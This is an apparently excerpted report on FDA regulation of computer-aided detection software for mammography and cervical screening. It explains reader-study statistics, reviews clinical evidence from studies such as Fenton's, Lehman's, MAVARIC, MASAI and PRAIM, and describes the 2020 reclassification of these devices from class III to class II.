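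Hologic's 2025 submission for Genius AI Detection 2.0 followed similar logic and included no reader study, although this guidance doesn't cover the product because it also characterises lesions. The current regulation for mammography CADe devices also leaves some room to skip the study. According to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the device improves readers' performance, but the testing can consist of standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable".

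### How a reader study works

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several clinicians read the same set of cases with and without the device. The design is called fully crossed if every reader reads every case both ways. In VuCOMP's study, 21 radiologists read 280 cases both ways, producing 11,760 readings. Each radiologist's readings with the software are compared with their own readings without it, so differences in skill between radiologists aren't mistaken for an effect of the software. According to the FDA, a fully crossed design gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases.

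For each case, VuCOMP's radiologists recorded whether they would recall the woman and gave a probability of cancer from 0 to 100%. The recall decisions supply sensitivity and specificity. The probabilities supply the AUC, which the FDA usually prefers as the main outcome because it doesn't depend on where each radiologist draws the line for recall. In symbols:

AUC = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

Here X is the score for a randomly chosen case with cancer and Y is the score for a randomly chosen case without it. If every cancer is paired with every healthy case, the estimated AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the cancer has the higher score, with each tie counted as half. If a reader scores three cancers at 90, 60 and 40 and three healthy cases at 50, 30 and 10, the cancer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the estimated AUC is 0.89.

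Pairing each of VuCOMP's 140 cancers with each of its 140 healthy cases gives 19,600 pairs for each radiologist. Across the 21 radiologists, the average AUC was 0.885 without M-Vu and 0.902 with it. The difference, after rounding, was 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.029). That is equivalent to about 300 more pairs in the right order per radiologist, although the study's statisticians fitted smooth curves instead of counting pairs.

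The confidence interval has to allow for two kinds of luck. Other radiologists might have benefited more or less from the software, and other cases might have suited it better or worse. Statisticians therefore treat both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the average change is:

variance ≈ (variation between readers ÷ R) + (variation between cases ÷ C) + (remaining variation ÷ (R × C))

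R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. If VuCOMP had doubled its readers to 42, the first and last terms would have halved, but the middle one would have stayed the same. A company can't make up for a small set of cases by hiring more radiologists. It could narrow the interval by leaving out the first term, but the result would then apply only to the radiologists who took part.

### Whether the reader found the right place

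The ordinary AUC does not measure whether the radiologist found the cancer in the correct place, which is a gap when testing a device meant to mark suspicious spots. Suppose a woman has a cancer in her left breast, and the radiologist misses it but suspects a harmless spot in her right breast. The case gets a high score and counts as a success, although the radiologist was wrong about both breasts.

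Localisation-based scoring closes this gap by giving credit only for suspicion in the right place. VuCOMP used the JAFROC figure of merit, which estimates the chance that a reader rates a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a non-malignant finding. It rose from 0.812 to 0.839 with M-Vu. Both values are below the corresponding AUCs, as expected for a harder task, but the improvement of 0.027 was larger than the improvement in AUC. So the gain in AUC doesn't seem to have come from radiologists recalling women with cancer because of suspicion in the wrong place. However, these measures need an accurate outline of every lesion, and their results depend on the rule for what counts as a hit.

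### Sequential and crossover reading

VuCOMP used a sequential design. Each radiologist read a case unaided, recorded an assessment, looked at M-Vu's marks and then recorded a second assessment. This design resembles the way clinics were supposed to use the device. It also removes much of the random variation between readings, because the same person judges the same case twice within minutes.

The FDA points out that a sequential design can overstate the software's benefit in two ways. Readers get extra time with each case, so some of the improvement may come from a second look instead of the marks. PAPNET's evidence had the same problem. Readers may also put less effort into the first assessment because they know a second is coming. One remedy is to end some cases after the unaided reading, without telling readers which ones until they have finished it.

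In a crossover design, readers read the cases in two sessions at least four weeks apart, so that they forget the images. In the first session they read half the cases with the device and half without it, and in the second they switch the halves. Any general difference between the sessions, such as growing familiarity with the task, cancels out. But people don't judge an image in exactly the same way a month later, and this extra variation makes a small effect harder to detect.

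Crossover designs suit devices that show their marks from the start, since readers using these devices never make a separate unaided assessment. PowerLook Tomo Detection, for example, blends its findings into the image. Its main reader study had 240 cases and 20 radiologists, according to Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software*. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the product warns that the blended areas may hide other things the radiologist would want to see.

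Radiologists can also read differently from the way the manufacturer recommends. For this reason, the FDA's advisers recommended that makers of mammography CADe devices test both concurrent and sequential reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. The guidance is more lenient and recommends only that the reading scenarios match the device's intended use.

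### What counts as success

Before the study begins, the FDA wants the company to write down its hypothesis, main outcome, statistical analysis and criteria for success, and to justify the numbers of readers and cases. The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the device, so they shouldn't all come from one clinic. The study usually compares reading with the device to reading without it, but a company can also compare its device with the predicate or, if the device acts as a second reader, with two clinicians reading each case.

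The FDA's 510(k) guidance sets no minimum improvement. For a company that can't test its predicate directly, it describes a statistically significant gain over unaided reading, which the agency then compares with the predicate's gain. Statistical significance means only that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough readers and cases, even a trivial gain would be statistically significant. How large the gain should be depends partly on who sets the threshold. Companies also can't fully predict what the agency will want. Innolitics' *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022), a commentary for manufacturers, reports that the FDA's expectations for these studies still varied considerably in early 2024.

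### Why test sets contain so many cancers

Half the cases in VuCOMP's study had cancer, compared with about one in 150 women in ordinary US screening. To get 140 cancers from ordinary screening, the company would have needed about 21,000 mammograms, which would take one radiologist 700 hours to read once at two minutes each. At the same rate, the study's 280 cases take about nine hours.

Enrichment also makes it possible to detect small effects. M-Vu raised average sensitivity from 86.5% to 90.1%. A company that tested for that change by comparing two separate groups of women in routine screening would need about 1,250 cancers in each group, or roughly 190,000 women, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A reader study can detect it with a few hundred images because the same people read the same cancers twice. This is a strong argument for requiring reader studies before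 marketing, since few companies could afford such a large screening study for every new version of a program.

The cost is that positive predictive value no longer means what it would in a clinic, because it depends on how common cancer is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table shows what happens when a reader with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity looks at 100,000 cases.

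| | Half have cancer | 0.5% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 50,000 | 500 |
| Cancers recalled | 42,500 | 425 |
| Healthy cases recalled | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 4% |

Enrichment has no such direct effect on sensitivity, specificity and AUC, because each group's results don't depend on how many people are in the other. Studies use these measures as outcomes for this reason, but they can still make an aid's benefits look larger, relative to its false alarms, than they would be in ordinary screening. In VuCOMP's study, M-Vu helped the average radiologist recall about five more of the 140 cancers, while false alarms rose by fewer than four among the 140 healthy cases. If the same changes in sensitivity and specificity held for 10,000 women in ordinary screening, radiologists would find two or three more cancers and recall about 260 more healthy women.

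How large the benefit seems also depends on how it is described. The Innolitics copy of the FDA's summary reports VuCOMP's 3.6-point gain in sensitivity both as 4.2% more cancers detected and as 26.7% of missed cancers detected, and both figures are correct.

### Where reader studies can mislead

Radiologists may read differently in a study than at work. They know that no patient depends on their answers, and they soon notice that cancer is much more common than usual. In VuCOMP's study of M-Vu, radiologists reading without the device recalled 35% of the healthy cases, while those in the national data that Onega and colleagues analysed recalled about 8%. Harder cases and older film images may explain part of the gap. But recalling a third of healthy women would seriously disrupt a real screening programme, so the study's radiologists must have read much more suspiciously than radiologists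 do in clinics.

Researchers knew about this problem before the FDA approved ImageChecker. At an FDA workshop on computer-aided diagnosis (FDA, 1996), David Zahniser of Cytyc warned that too many diseased cases in a trial can affect readers' vigilance, and that taking part in any trial raises it. He proposed a comparison group under the same conditions, so that both groups would be equally alert. Reader studies do this, but it works fully only if the device helps alert readers as much as ordinary ones. Alert readers overlook less, which leaves the software less to find, while readers who expect cancer may be quicker to believe the software's marks. A study could therefore understate or overstate the device's benefit.

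Software can also make people less vigilant, but a sequential study is poorly suited to detecting this because it requires readers to complete an unaided assessment before they see the software's marks. In a busy clinic nobody enforces that, and a radiologist who trusts the software may rush the first reading.

Patient Care, a publication for doctors, reported results that fit this worry. Overall, radiologists identified 63.2% of cancers that appeared within a year when they read without CAD and 62% when they read with it. For cancers that the software had marked, sensitivity hardly changed (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it). For those it hadn't marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. Some radiologists may have taken a missing mark as a sign that a suspicious area was harmless. An overall average can hide this drop, so it would help if reader studies reported marked and unmarked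 cancers separately. Studies of routine mammography are needed to determine whether such losses outweigh the gains in daily use.

Unrepresentative cases cause a different kind of error. The VuCOMP study excluded women who were pregnant or nursing, some women with implants, and anyone whose records were too incomplete to establish the right answer. The exclusions were reasonable, but the results don't directly apply to the women left out. Stress testing, which favors difficult cases, can exaggerate the benefit if the device helps most with those cases. The FDA acknowledges this but still encourages stress testing because it needs fewer cases and shows how the device performs in important subgroups.

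The right answers in these tests are also less certain than they look. In the study Burhenne reported, the cancer was visible in retrospect on 67% of the earlier mammograms, but the blinded panels would have recalled only 27%. Radiologists had therefore missed either 286 cancers or 115, depending on the standard. Biopsy doesn't settle which standard to use, because it proves that a woman had cancer but not that a competent radiologist could have seen it on the earlier image. VuCOMP's 15-month window has a similar weakness, because some cancers diagnosed a year later may not have been visible on the test mammogram.

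The last problem gets worse over time because good test cases are expensive and companies want to reuse them. Each use can show a company what works on those particular cases. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a program on the same 140 cancers, and each has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 85% by luck. Versions of one program tend to make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the company would still be choosing the luckiest version. This can happen even if no test image enters the training set.

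R2, for example, reused data from the trials behind ImageChecker's 1998 approval to test an updated version, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. This made the old and new versions easy to compare. But the company already had results on those cases when it developed the update. That doesn't show that anyone tuned the software to them.

The FDA discourages reusing test cases but doesn't forbid it. It recommends that companies draw cases at random from a growing collection, retire outdated images and limit each case to a small number of uses. Developers should see only summary results, and each new reader study should have new readers. Companies should also report results separately for new and reused cases, since a program that does much better on the reused ones has probably been fitted to them. The agency also wants companies to log every time they use the test data, including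 uses whose results they never submit.

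## What happened when approved devices entered routine practice

When ImageChecker came to market in 1998, it was reported to help detect almost eight more of every 100 breast cancers. A study of dozens of ordinary American clinics, published nine years later, found no clear sign of that gain. By then Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, had been paying for the software for about six years.

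Congress had ordered Medicare to cover CAD. AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, an article on a radiology news site, dates it to 2001, and Medicare raised the payment the following year. Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 the figure was 74%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

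Clinics received a fee for each exam they ran through the software, regardless of the result. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 an exam and many private insurers paid more than $20, so a clinic that screened 10,000 women a year could collect roughly $70,000 to $200,000. Nationally, the cost was more than $400 million a year. The payment arrangement did not require clinics or manufacturers to find out whether the software was helping.

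### Before and after CAD in American clinics

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first of these studies in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2007. They collected 429,345 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, and used cancer registries to see which women received a diagnosis within a year. Seven of the facilities installed ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities before and after installation, and compare both periods with the 36 facilities that never used CAD.

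In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study in JAMA Internal Medicine of 625,625 digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. They answered a common objection to Fenton's study, that the radiologists in it were still learning to use an early product on film images.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
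|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Women with cancer | 438 | 156 | 639 | 2,520 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 exams | 14.7 | 17.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

In Fenton's seven clinics, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers detected barely changed. The share of those cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), meaning abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37%. Some DCIS never becomes dangerous, so a device that mainly finds more of it may save few lives.

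The study measured sensitivity much less precisely, because only 156 women had cancer after CAD arrived. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, a range that includes both no improvement and the full improvement the FDA had reported. Fenton and colleagues thought a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms. They also estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. That estimate seems to assume that sensitivity really rose by 3.6 points, which is uncertain. The raw detection rates would give about 600 recalls per additional cancer, and either figure could be far off.

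Clinics were not randomly assigned to use CAD. Those that adopted it had younger patients and less experienced radiologists than the others, and something else may have changed around the time they installed it. Their recall rate rose well above that of the clinics without CAD, which recalled 11.2% of women, so a drift back to normal from an unusually low starting rate would not explain the whole increase.

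The harm looked smaller in a follow-up by Fenton's group, summarised in NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. It covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. The recall rate at those 25 rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a sixth of the increase in the earlier study, and sensitivity did not change. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) reports that CAD did improve sensitivity at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, which compared single readings with CAD, single readings without it and double readings. But this was one practice looking back at its own records, and it did not assign the readings at random.

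Lehman's study had enough cancers to be more informative. The confidence interval for sensitivity was 83.6% to 86.9% with CAD and 84.5% to 89.7% without it. CAD probably did no harm overall, but these numbers are very hard to reconcile with a gain of eight points. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

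This study was not randomised either. Radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult mammograms, and the researchers could not adjust for radiologists' experience. The two groups of women also differed in racial makeup, with white women accounting for 83% of exams with CAD and 49% of those without. The researchers adjusted for race, age, time since the last mammogram and several other factors. Any remaining difference would have to be large and work against CAD to hide the promised benefit.

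In a commentary published with Lehman's paper and adapted by MDedge, a medical news service, Fenton called on Congress to rescind Medicare coverage of computer-aided detection. He also said society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had proved they worked in practice and justified their cost.

### An English trial of CAD as the second reader

CADET II, a large randomised trial of early CAD in England, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. Double reading is standard in at least 12 European countries, but one radiologist normally reads a mammogram in the US, according to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*. The trial did not make the comparison relevant to US practice, which is between one reader with CAD and one reader without it.

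*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from mammograms read both ways, so the random assignment matters less than in an ordinary trial. Of the 227 cancers detected in the group that had both, double reading found 199 and single reading with CAD found 198. Double reading led to the recall of 3.4% of women and single reading with CAD to the recall of 3.9%, a difference of about five women per 1,000.

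The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers but differed on many of them. If each of the 227 cancers turned up on at least one of the two readings, only 170 were found by both methods, and each method found nearly 30 that the other missed. Cancers that both methods missed are not counted in the 227, so the reported sensitivities of about 87% are too high.

This was a good result for CAD as a replacement for a second radiologist. But the trial had no group in which one radiologist read without CAD, and that was the comparison that mattered in the US. A second reader generally finds more cancers, so CAD probably helped, but how much depends on how well the English readers would have done alone. They also recalled women at less than a third of the rate of the radiologists who used CAD in Fenton's clinics, so they may have been better at dismissing false marks.

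### MAVARIC and the cervical slides

The machines that read cervical slides faced an even harder test in Britain. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) studied samples from 72,837 women in the Manchester area, randomly assigning a third of the slides to manual reading only and the rest to both manual and automation-assisted reading. The trial used the ThinPrep Imaging System and FocalPoint, which ranks slides and sets some aside as needing no further review, much as AutoPap did.

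When the two readings of a slide differed, doctors acted on the worse result. Women went for colposcopy if they had high-grade abnormalities, or if they had low-grade ones and tested positive for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancers. The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes of at least moderate grade. This outcome provided stronger evidence than the trial behind ThinPrep's approval, in which pathologists had decided the right answer by re-examining the same slides.

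In the MAVARIC trial, automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for CIN2+. If manual reading catches 79% of such disease, assisted reading would catch about 73%. Specificity was 0.6% higher, which Kitchener and colleagues thought too small to matter clinically. In the American approval trial, the ThinPrep imager had raised sensitivity for borderline-or-worse slides by 6.4 points. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because MAVARIC combined two systems, used a different outcome and compared them with different human readers. But a laboratory that had bought the imager because of the approval trial had reason to worry about MAVARIC's results.

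In most of the missed cases, the software had shown the abnormal cells to the cytologist, who did not recognise them as abnormal. The staff also found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred the old method.

FocalPoint was more dependable in its most controversial function, clearing slides without human review, than when it assisted human reviewers. The system marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides accounted for only 3.1% of the CIN2+ detected. In 1996 the FDA's advisers had refused to accept AutoPap, a machine of the same kind, for this purpose without better evidence.

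Assisted readers got through 60% to 80% more slides a day, but equipment costs cancelled most of the saving. Each case of CIN2+ cost £2,892 to find with automation and £2,838 without. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation, although they thought the "no further review" function could save staff time.

### Why the promised benefit did not appear

False marks are part of the explanation. Even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, as its most optimistic supporters believed, it would find about one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. Lehman and colleagues calculated that the radiologist would have to pick out the mark on that cancer among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

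Radiologists can act on too many of the software's marks or ignore too many. In Fenton's first study they seem to have acted on many of them, because recalls rose by 31 for every 1,000 women. The increase was five in his follow-up, and Lehman's study found none. Perhaps radiologists learned to ignore the marks, which would prevent needless recalls but also remove most of the benefit. There is little evidence of such learning, though. Fenton's results barely changed when his group excluded the first three months after installation, and Lehman's did not change when her group excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD. The software also improved over the period, and clinics moved from film to digital images, which may help explain the smaller increases.

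Readers can also trust the software too much. In the experiment that Patient Care reported, radiologists using CAD became worse at recognising cancers that the software had not marked. Over-trust could explain the lower sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists when they used CAD, but so could other differences between the places where they had CAD and the places where they didn't. In MAVARIC, readers often missed cells that the machine had shown them, which suggests a different problem.

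People also misread the test results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers appeared before their next screen. CAD raised the share of cancers they identified from 32.2% to 42.1% and the share of healthy cases they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. That was 58 more correct readings of cancer cases and 118 more false alarms, or about two false alarms for each additional correct reading, which looks like a good trade-off.

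As with VuCOMP's study, the trade-off looks much worse at the cancer rates found in ordinary screening. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer, the same changes mean roughly 140 more false alarms for each additional cancer detected, close to Fenton's estimate of 157.

Medicare's payment rules help explain why so many clinics bought CAD and kept using it after the disappointing results came in, but not why it failed to improve accuracy. If payment had depended on evidence of benefit, manufacturers would have had a reason to run the large studies themselves. Of the explanations for CAD's failure to improve accuracy, the large number of false marks and the misleading test conditions seem to have the best support, while the evidence on how radiologists' behaviour changed is patchier.

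### Newer software in Sweden and Germany

In February 2026 the National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank, used Lehman's results to argue against exempting CAD devices from FDA review. Its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) pointed out that better detection metrics had not brought a meaningful clinical benefit in routine practice. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence from practice, but it doesn't show that current products fail. Those products use neural networks trained on very large collections of images, and the two biggest studies used them for different tasks from ImageChecker's.

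The Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The software scored every exam from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. Earlier results had shown 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

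Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's final results therefore concentrate on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). These tend to be more aggressive, according to Lund University, where the trial's leader works. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

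There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so a real reduction is plausible but unproven, and AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut goes too far. The study was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 only just met that standard.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. There were about 82 interval cancers (those found between screens) with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of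 the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screen, and some might never have caused trouble. The gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers and not for cancers in situ, which is somewhat reassuring.

MASAI is the strongest evidence so far that AI can take over part of the work of double reading without obvious harm. It is less informative about American practice, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

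The German study, PRAIM, was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, all of which used double reading. The software, made by the German company Vara, labelled more than half of the exams as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged an exam clear but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the radiologist where to look.

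The safety net produced far fewer false alarms than early CAD. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in 260,739 exams, about one in every 117 exams, whereas ImageChecker averaged nearly three marks per exam. They changed their minds after 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer, about one for every 11 alerts overall. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

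After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the exams it had labelled normal and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. Their checks suggest that the adjustment worked, but it would not have been necessary in a randomised trial.

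More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, as with ImageChecker in Fenton's clinics, and PRAIM does not yet have results on interval cancers. Radiologists may also have trusted the software too much. They spent a median of 16 seconds on exams labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. Among exams the software classified as normal, the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, while the control group, which couldn't see the labels, found 25 in 107,164. The numbers of cancers are small and unadjusted, so the difference may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their exams.

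Newer software for cervical slides has also had encouraging results. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a cohort study of 700,000 women, AI-assisted reading was more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading. This is the opposite of the MAVARIC result, but unlike MAVARIC, the study was not randomized.

Good results on stored images can fail to carry over to a live clinic. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past exams from Britain's National Health Service and found it more sensitive than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared over 39 months). They then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new images differed enough from the old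 ones that the software's cut-offs needed resetting.

### How few devices have had such trials

Most AI devices have far less evidence behind them than this. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American trial register, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, for trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Researchers had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, for three devices (0.2%).

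Radiology did worst, with registered trials for only three of its 1,059 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because a search like this can miss trials registered abroad, such as PRAIM, which is in a German register. But the gap is far too wide for missed trials to explain all of it.

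Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to study at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and at least 2,000 afterwards, in multicentre trials that measure outcomes. That would be a big improvement for many devices, but it would help little in evaluating cancer screening. Only about ten of 2,000 women having a routine mammogram would have cancer, and MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to get even a fairly uncertain answer about interval cancers.

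Device regulators did not ask for most of the large studies. Health Technology Assessment, a British public research programme, chose MAVARIC's research question and specified its design. A cancer charity, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for MASAI, and the US National Cancer Institute supported both Fenton's first study and Lehman's. The FDA approved a protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker in 1999, but these other bodies paid for the research into what CAD did across many clinics. Screening programmes have reason to want such trials because they must decide whether to replace a second reader and will have to treat any cancers that the new arrangement misses.

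## How premarket requirements were loosened, and where the FDA refused

By 2018, two large studies had found little or no benefit from CAD in American mammography clinics. In June of that year, the FDA proposed to make the same kind of software easier to sell by replacing PMA with the 510(k) route, and it completed the change in January 2020. Two later proposals would have let companies sell new CAD devices without first showing the FDA any evidence, but neither took effect.

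| Date | Devices | What a company submitted before | What it would submit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | CADx for suspected cancers, CADt, CADe/x | A PMA application, or a De Novo request for the first of its kind | A 510(k) that meets the category's special controls |
| January 2020 | CADe for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay | A PMA application for each product | A 510(k) that meets the category's special controls |
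| January 2021 (withdrawn that April) | Several kinds of CAD device | A 510(k) for each product | Nothing |
| October 2025 (refused in April 2026) | CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt | A 510(k) for each product | Nothing, if the company already had a related clearance and followed a post-market plan |

### From individual approvals to shared categories

From 1998, every new computer-aided detection program for mammography needed its own premarket approval. VuCOMP still had to obtain one for M-Vu in 2012, although ImageChecker had been on sale for 14 years.

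Makers of some other CADe programs, such as those that look for growths in CT scans of the colon, could use a 510(k), an easier route to market. Medtech Insight's *US FDA drafts guidance on computer-assisted detection devices* reported that the FDA's draft guidance on CADe testing included a separate document on 510(k) submissions. The final 2012 guidance recommended reader studies for most of these products too, so using a 510(k) did not necessarily mean running a smaller study.

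De Novo decisions then opened the 510(k) route to newer kinds of software. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the ancestry of 98 CAD devices that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. The CADx category began in 2017 with QuantX, which helps radiologists judge breast lesions on MRI scans (the paper incorrectly lists mammograms). In 2018 the FDA created the triage category for a Viz.ai program that looks for signs of stroke, and the CADe/x category for OsteoDetect, which looks for wrist fractures.

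After these decisions, a program that only marked a suspicious place on a mammogram was in class III, but one that also scored it could be in class II, even though a score probably influences a radiologist more than a mark does. A manufacturer could benefit from this difference. The first version of PowerLook Tomo Detection went through PMA, but the second reached the market through a 510(k) before the 2020 order, with OsteoDetect as its predicate. So in 2020 the FDA was partly bringing the rules for older detection software into line with decisions it had already made about newer products.

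The FDA's June 2025 order on CADe/x devices probably changed nothing for applicants, although it looks like another move to a lower class. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* describes it as a classification through the De Novo process. The FDA had made that classification in 2018, and Youssef and colleagues counted 17 CADe/x devices that it had cleared by October 2023. The order seems to have added the 2018 decision to the Code of Federal Regulations seven years late. There was a similar delay for AI systems that read cervical slides. The FDA granted the De Novo request for Genius Cervical AI in 2024, but its log of device announcements, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a classification notice for such systems in November 2026.

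### The 2020 order

The January 2020 order covered CADe devices for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. It moved them into class II under a new regulation, 21 CFR 892.2070. The regulation's special controls require the manufacturer to provide:

- a description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations;
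- a description of the test methods and data, which the manufacturer must specify in advance;
- results showing that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population, with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each;
- software documentation, including a hazard analysis, cybersecurity information, and test results with criteria for passing and failing.

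The label must describe the intended patients and users, the training users need, and how they should read images with the device. It must also cover operating instructions, inputs and outputs, compatible equipment, and conditions in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. It must summarise the tests and break down the results by factors such as disease stage and lesion type.

These requirements kept much of what the FDA had asked for under PMA, including evidence that readers did better with the device. But the agency now judged each application partly by comparison with a predicate, and it could no longer attach a post-approval study to its decision in the way PMA allows.

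The legal question was whether general and special controls could give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. To answer it, the FDA relied on nearly 20 years of experience with these products. It had received no reports of device problems in the previous ten years. It had classified only one recall, which happened because a company had distributed a product without approval, not because the software had performed badly.

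Only two people or organisations commented on the proposal. One supported it but wanted three more special controls: post-market data to compare with the results submitted for clearance, periodic retraining of clinicians, and a quality assurance process to check that the software kept working as expected. The FDA rejected all three. It thought the labelling rules covered training adequately and the existing quality rules made a separate quality assurance requirement unnecessary. It also said it could still order post-market surveillance of class II devices in certain circumstances.

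The FDA said that it had not required post-market studies in its years of regulating these devices and had seen no signals that they were necessary. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the FDA's approval in 1999 of a protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker. The agency may have been referring only to later products or to a different legal power.

The lack of signals is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In Lehman's study, radiologists using CAD missed about 370 cancers. A hospital would have had little reason to report any of these as a device problem, because the software had worked as designed and a person had made the decision. Problem reports can reveal a program that crashes or mixes up patients' images, but they're a poor way to learn whether radiologists detect more cancer with it. Fenton's and Lehman's studies examined this directly, but the FDA discussed neither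 in the final order.

Even so, the order probably reduced protection less than the change of class suggests. ImageChecker had gone through PMA and still disappointed in practice. Keeping mammography software in class III would have preserved a more demanding review, but would not by itself have produced better studies.

The FDA also considered exempting these devices from the 510(k), formally called premarket notification. The law allows the agency to exempt a class II device if notification is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness, but the FDA decided that it was necessary for these devices.

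### How equivalence can drift

The predicate for a new device may have reached the market by comparison with an older one. In what critics call predicate creep, each comparison can be reasonable while the last device in the chain has little in common with the first.

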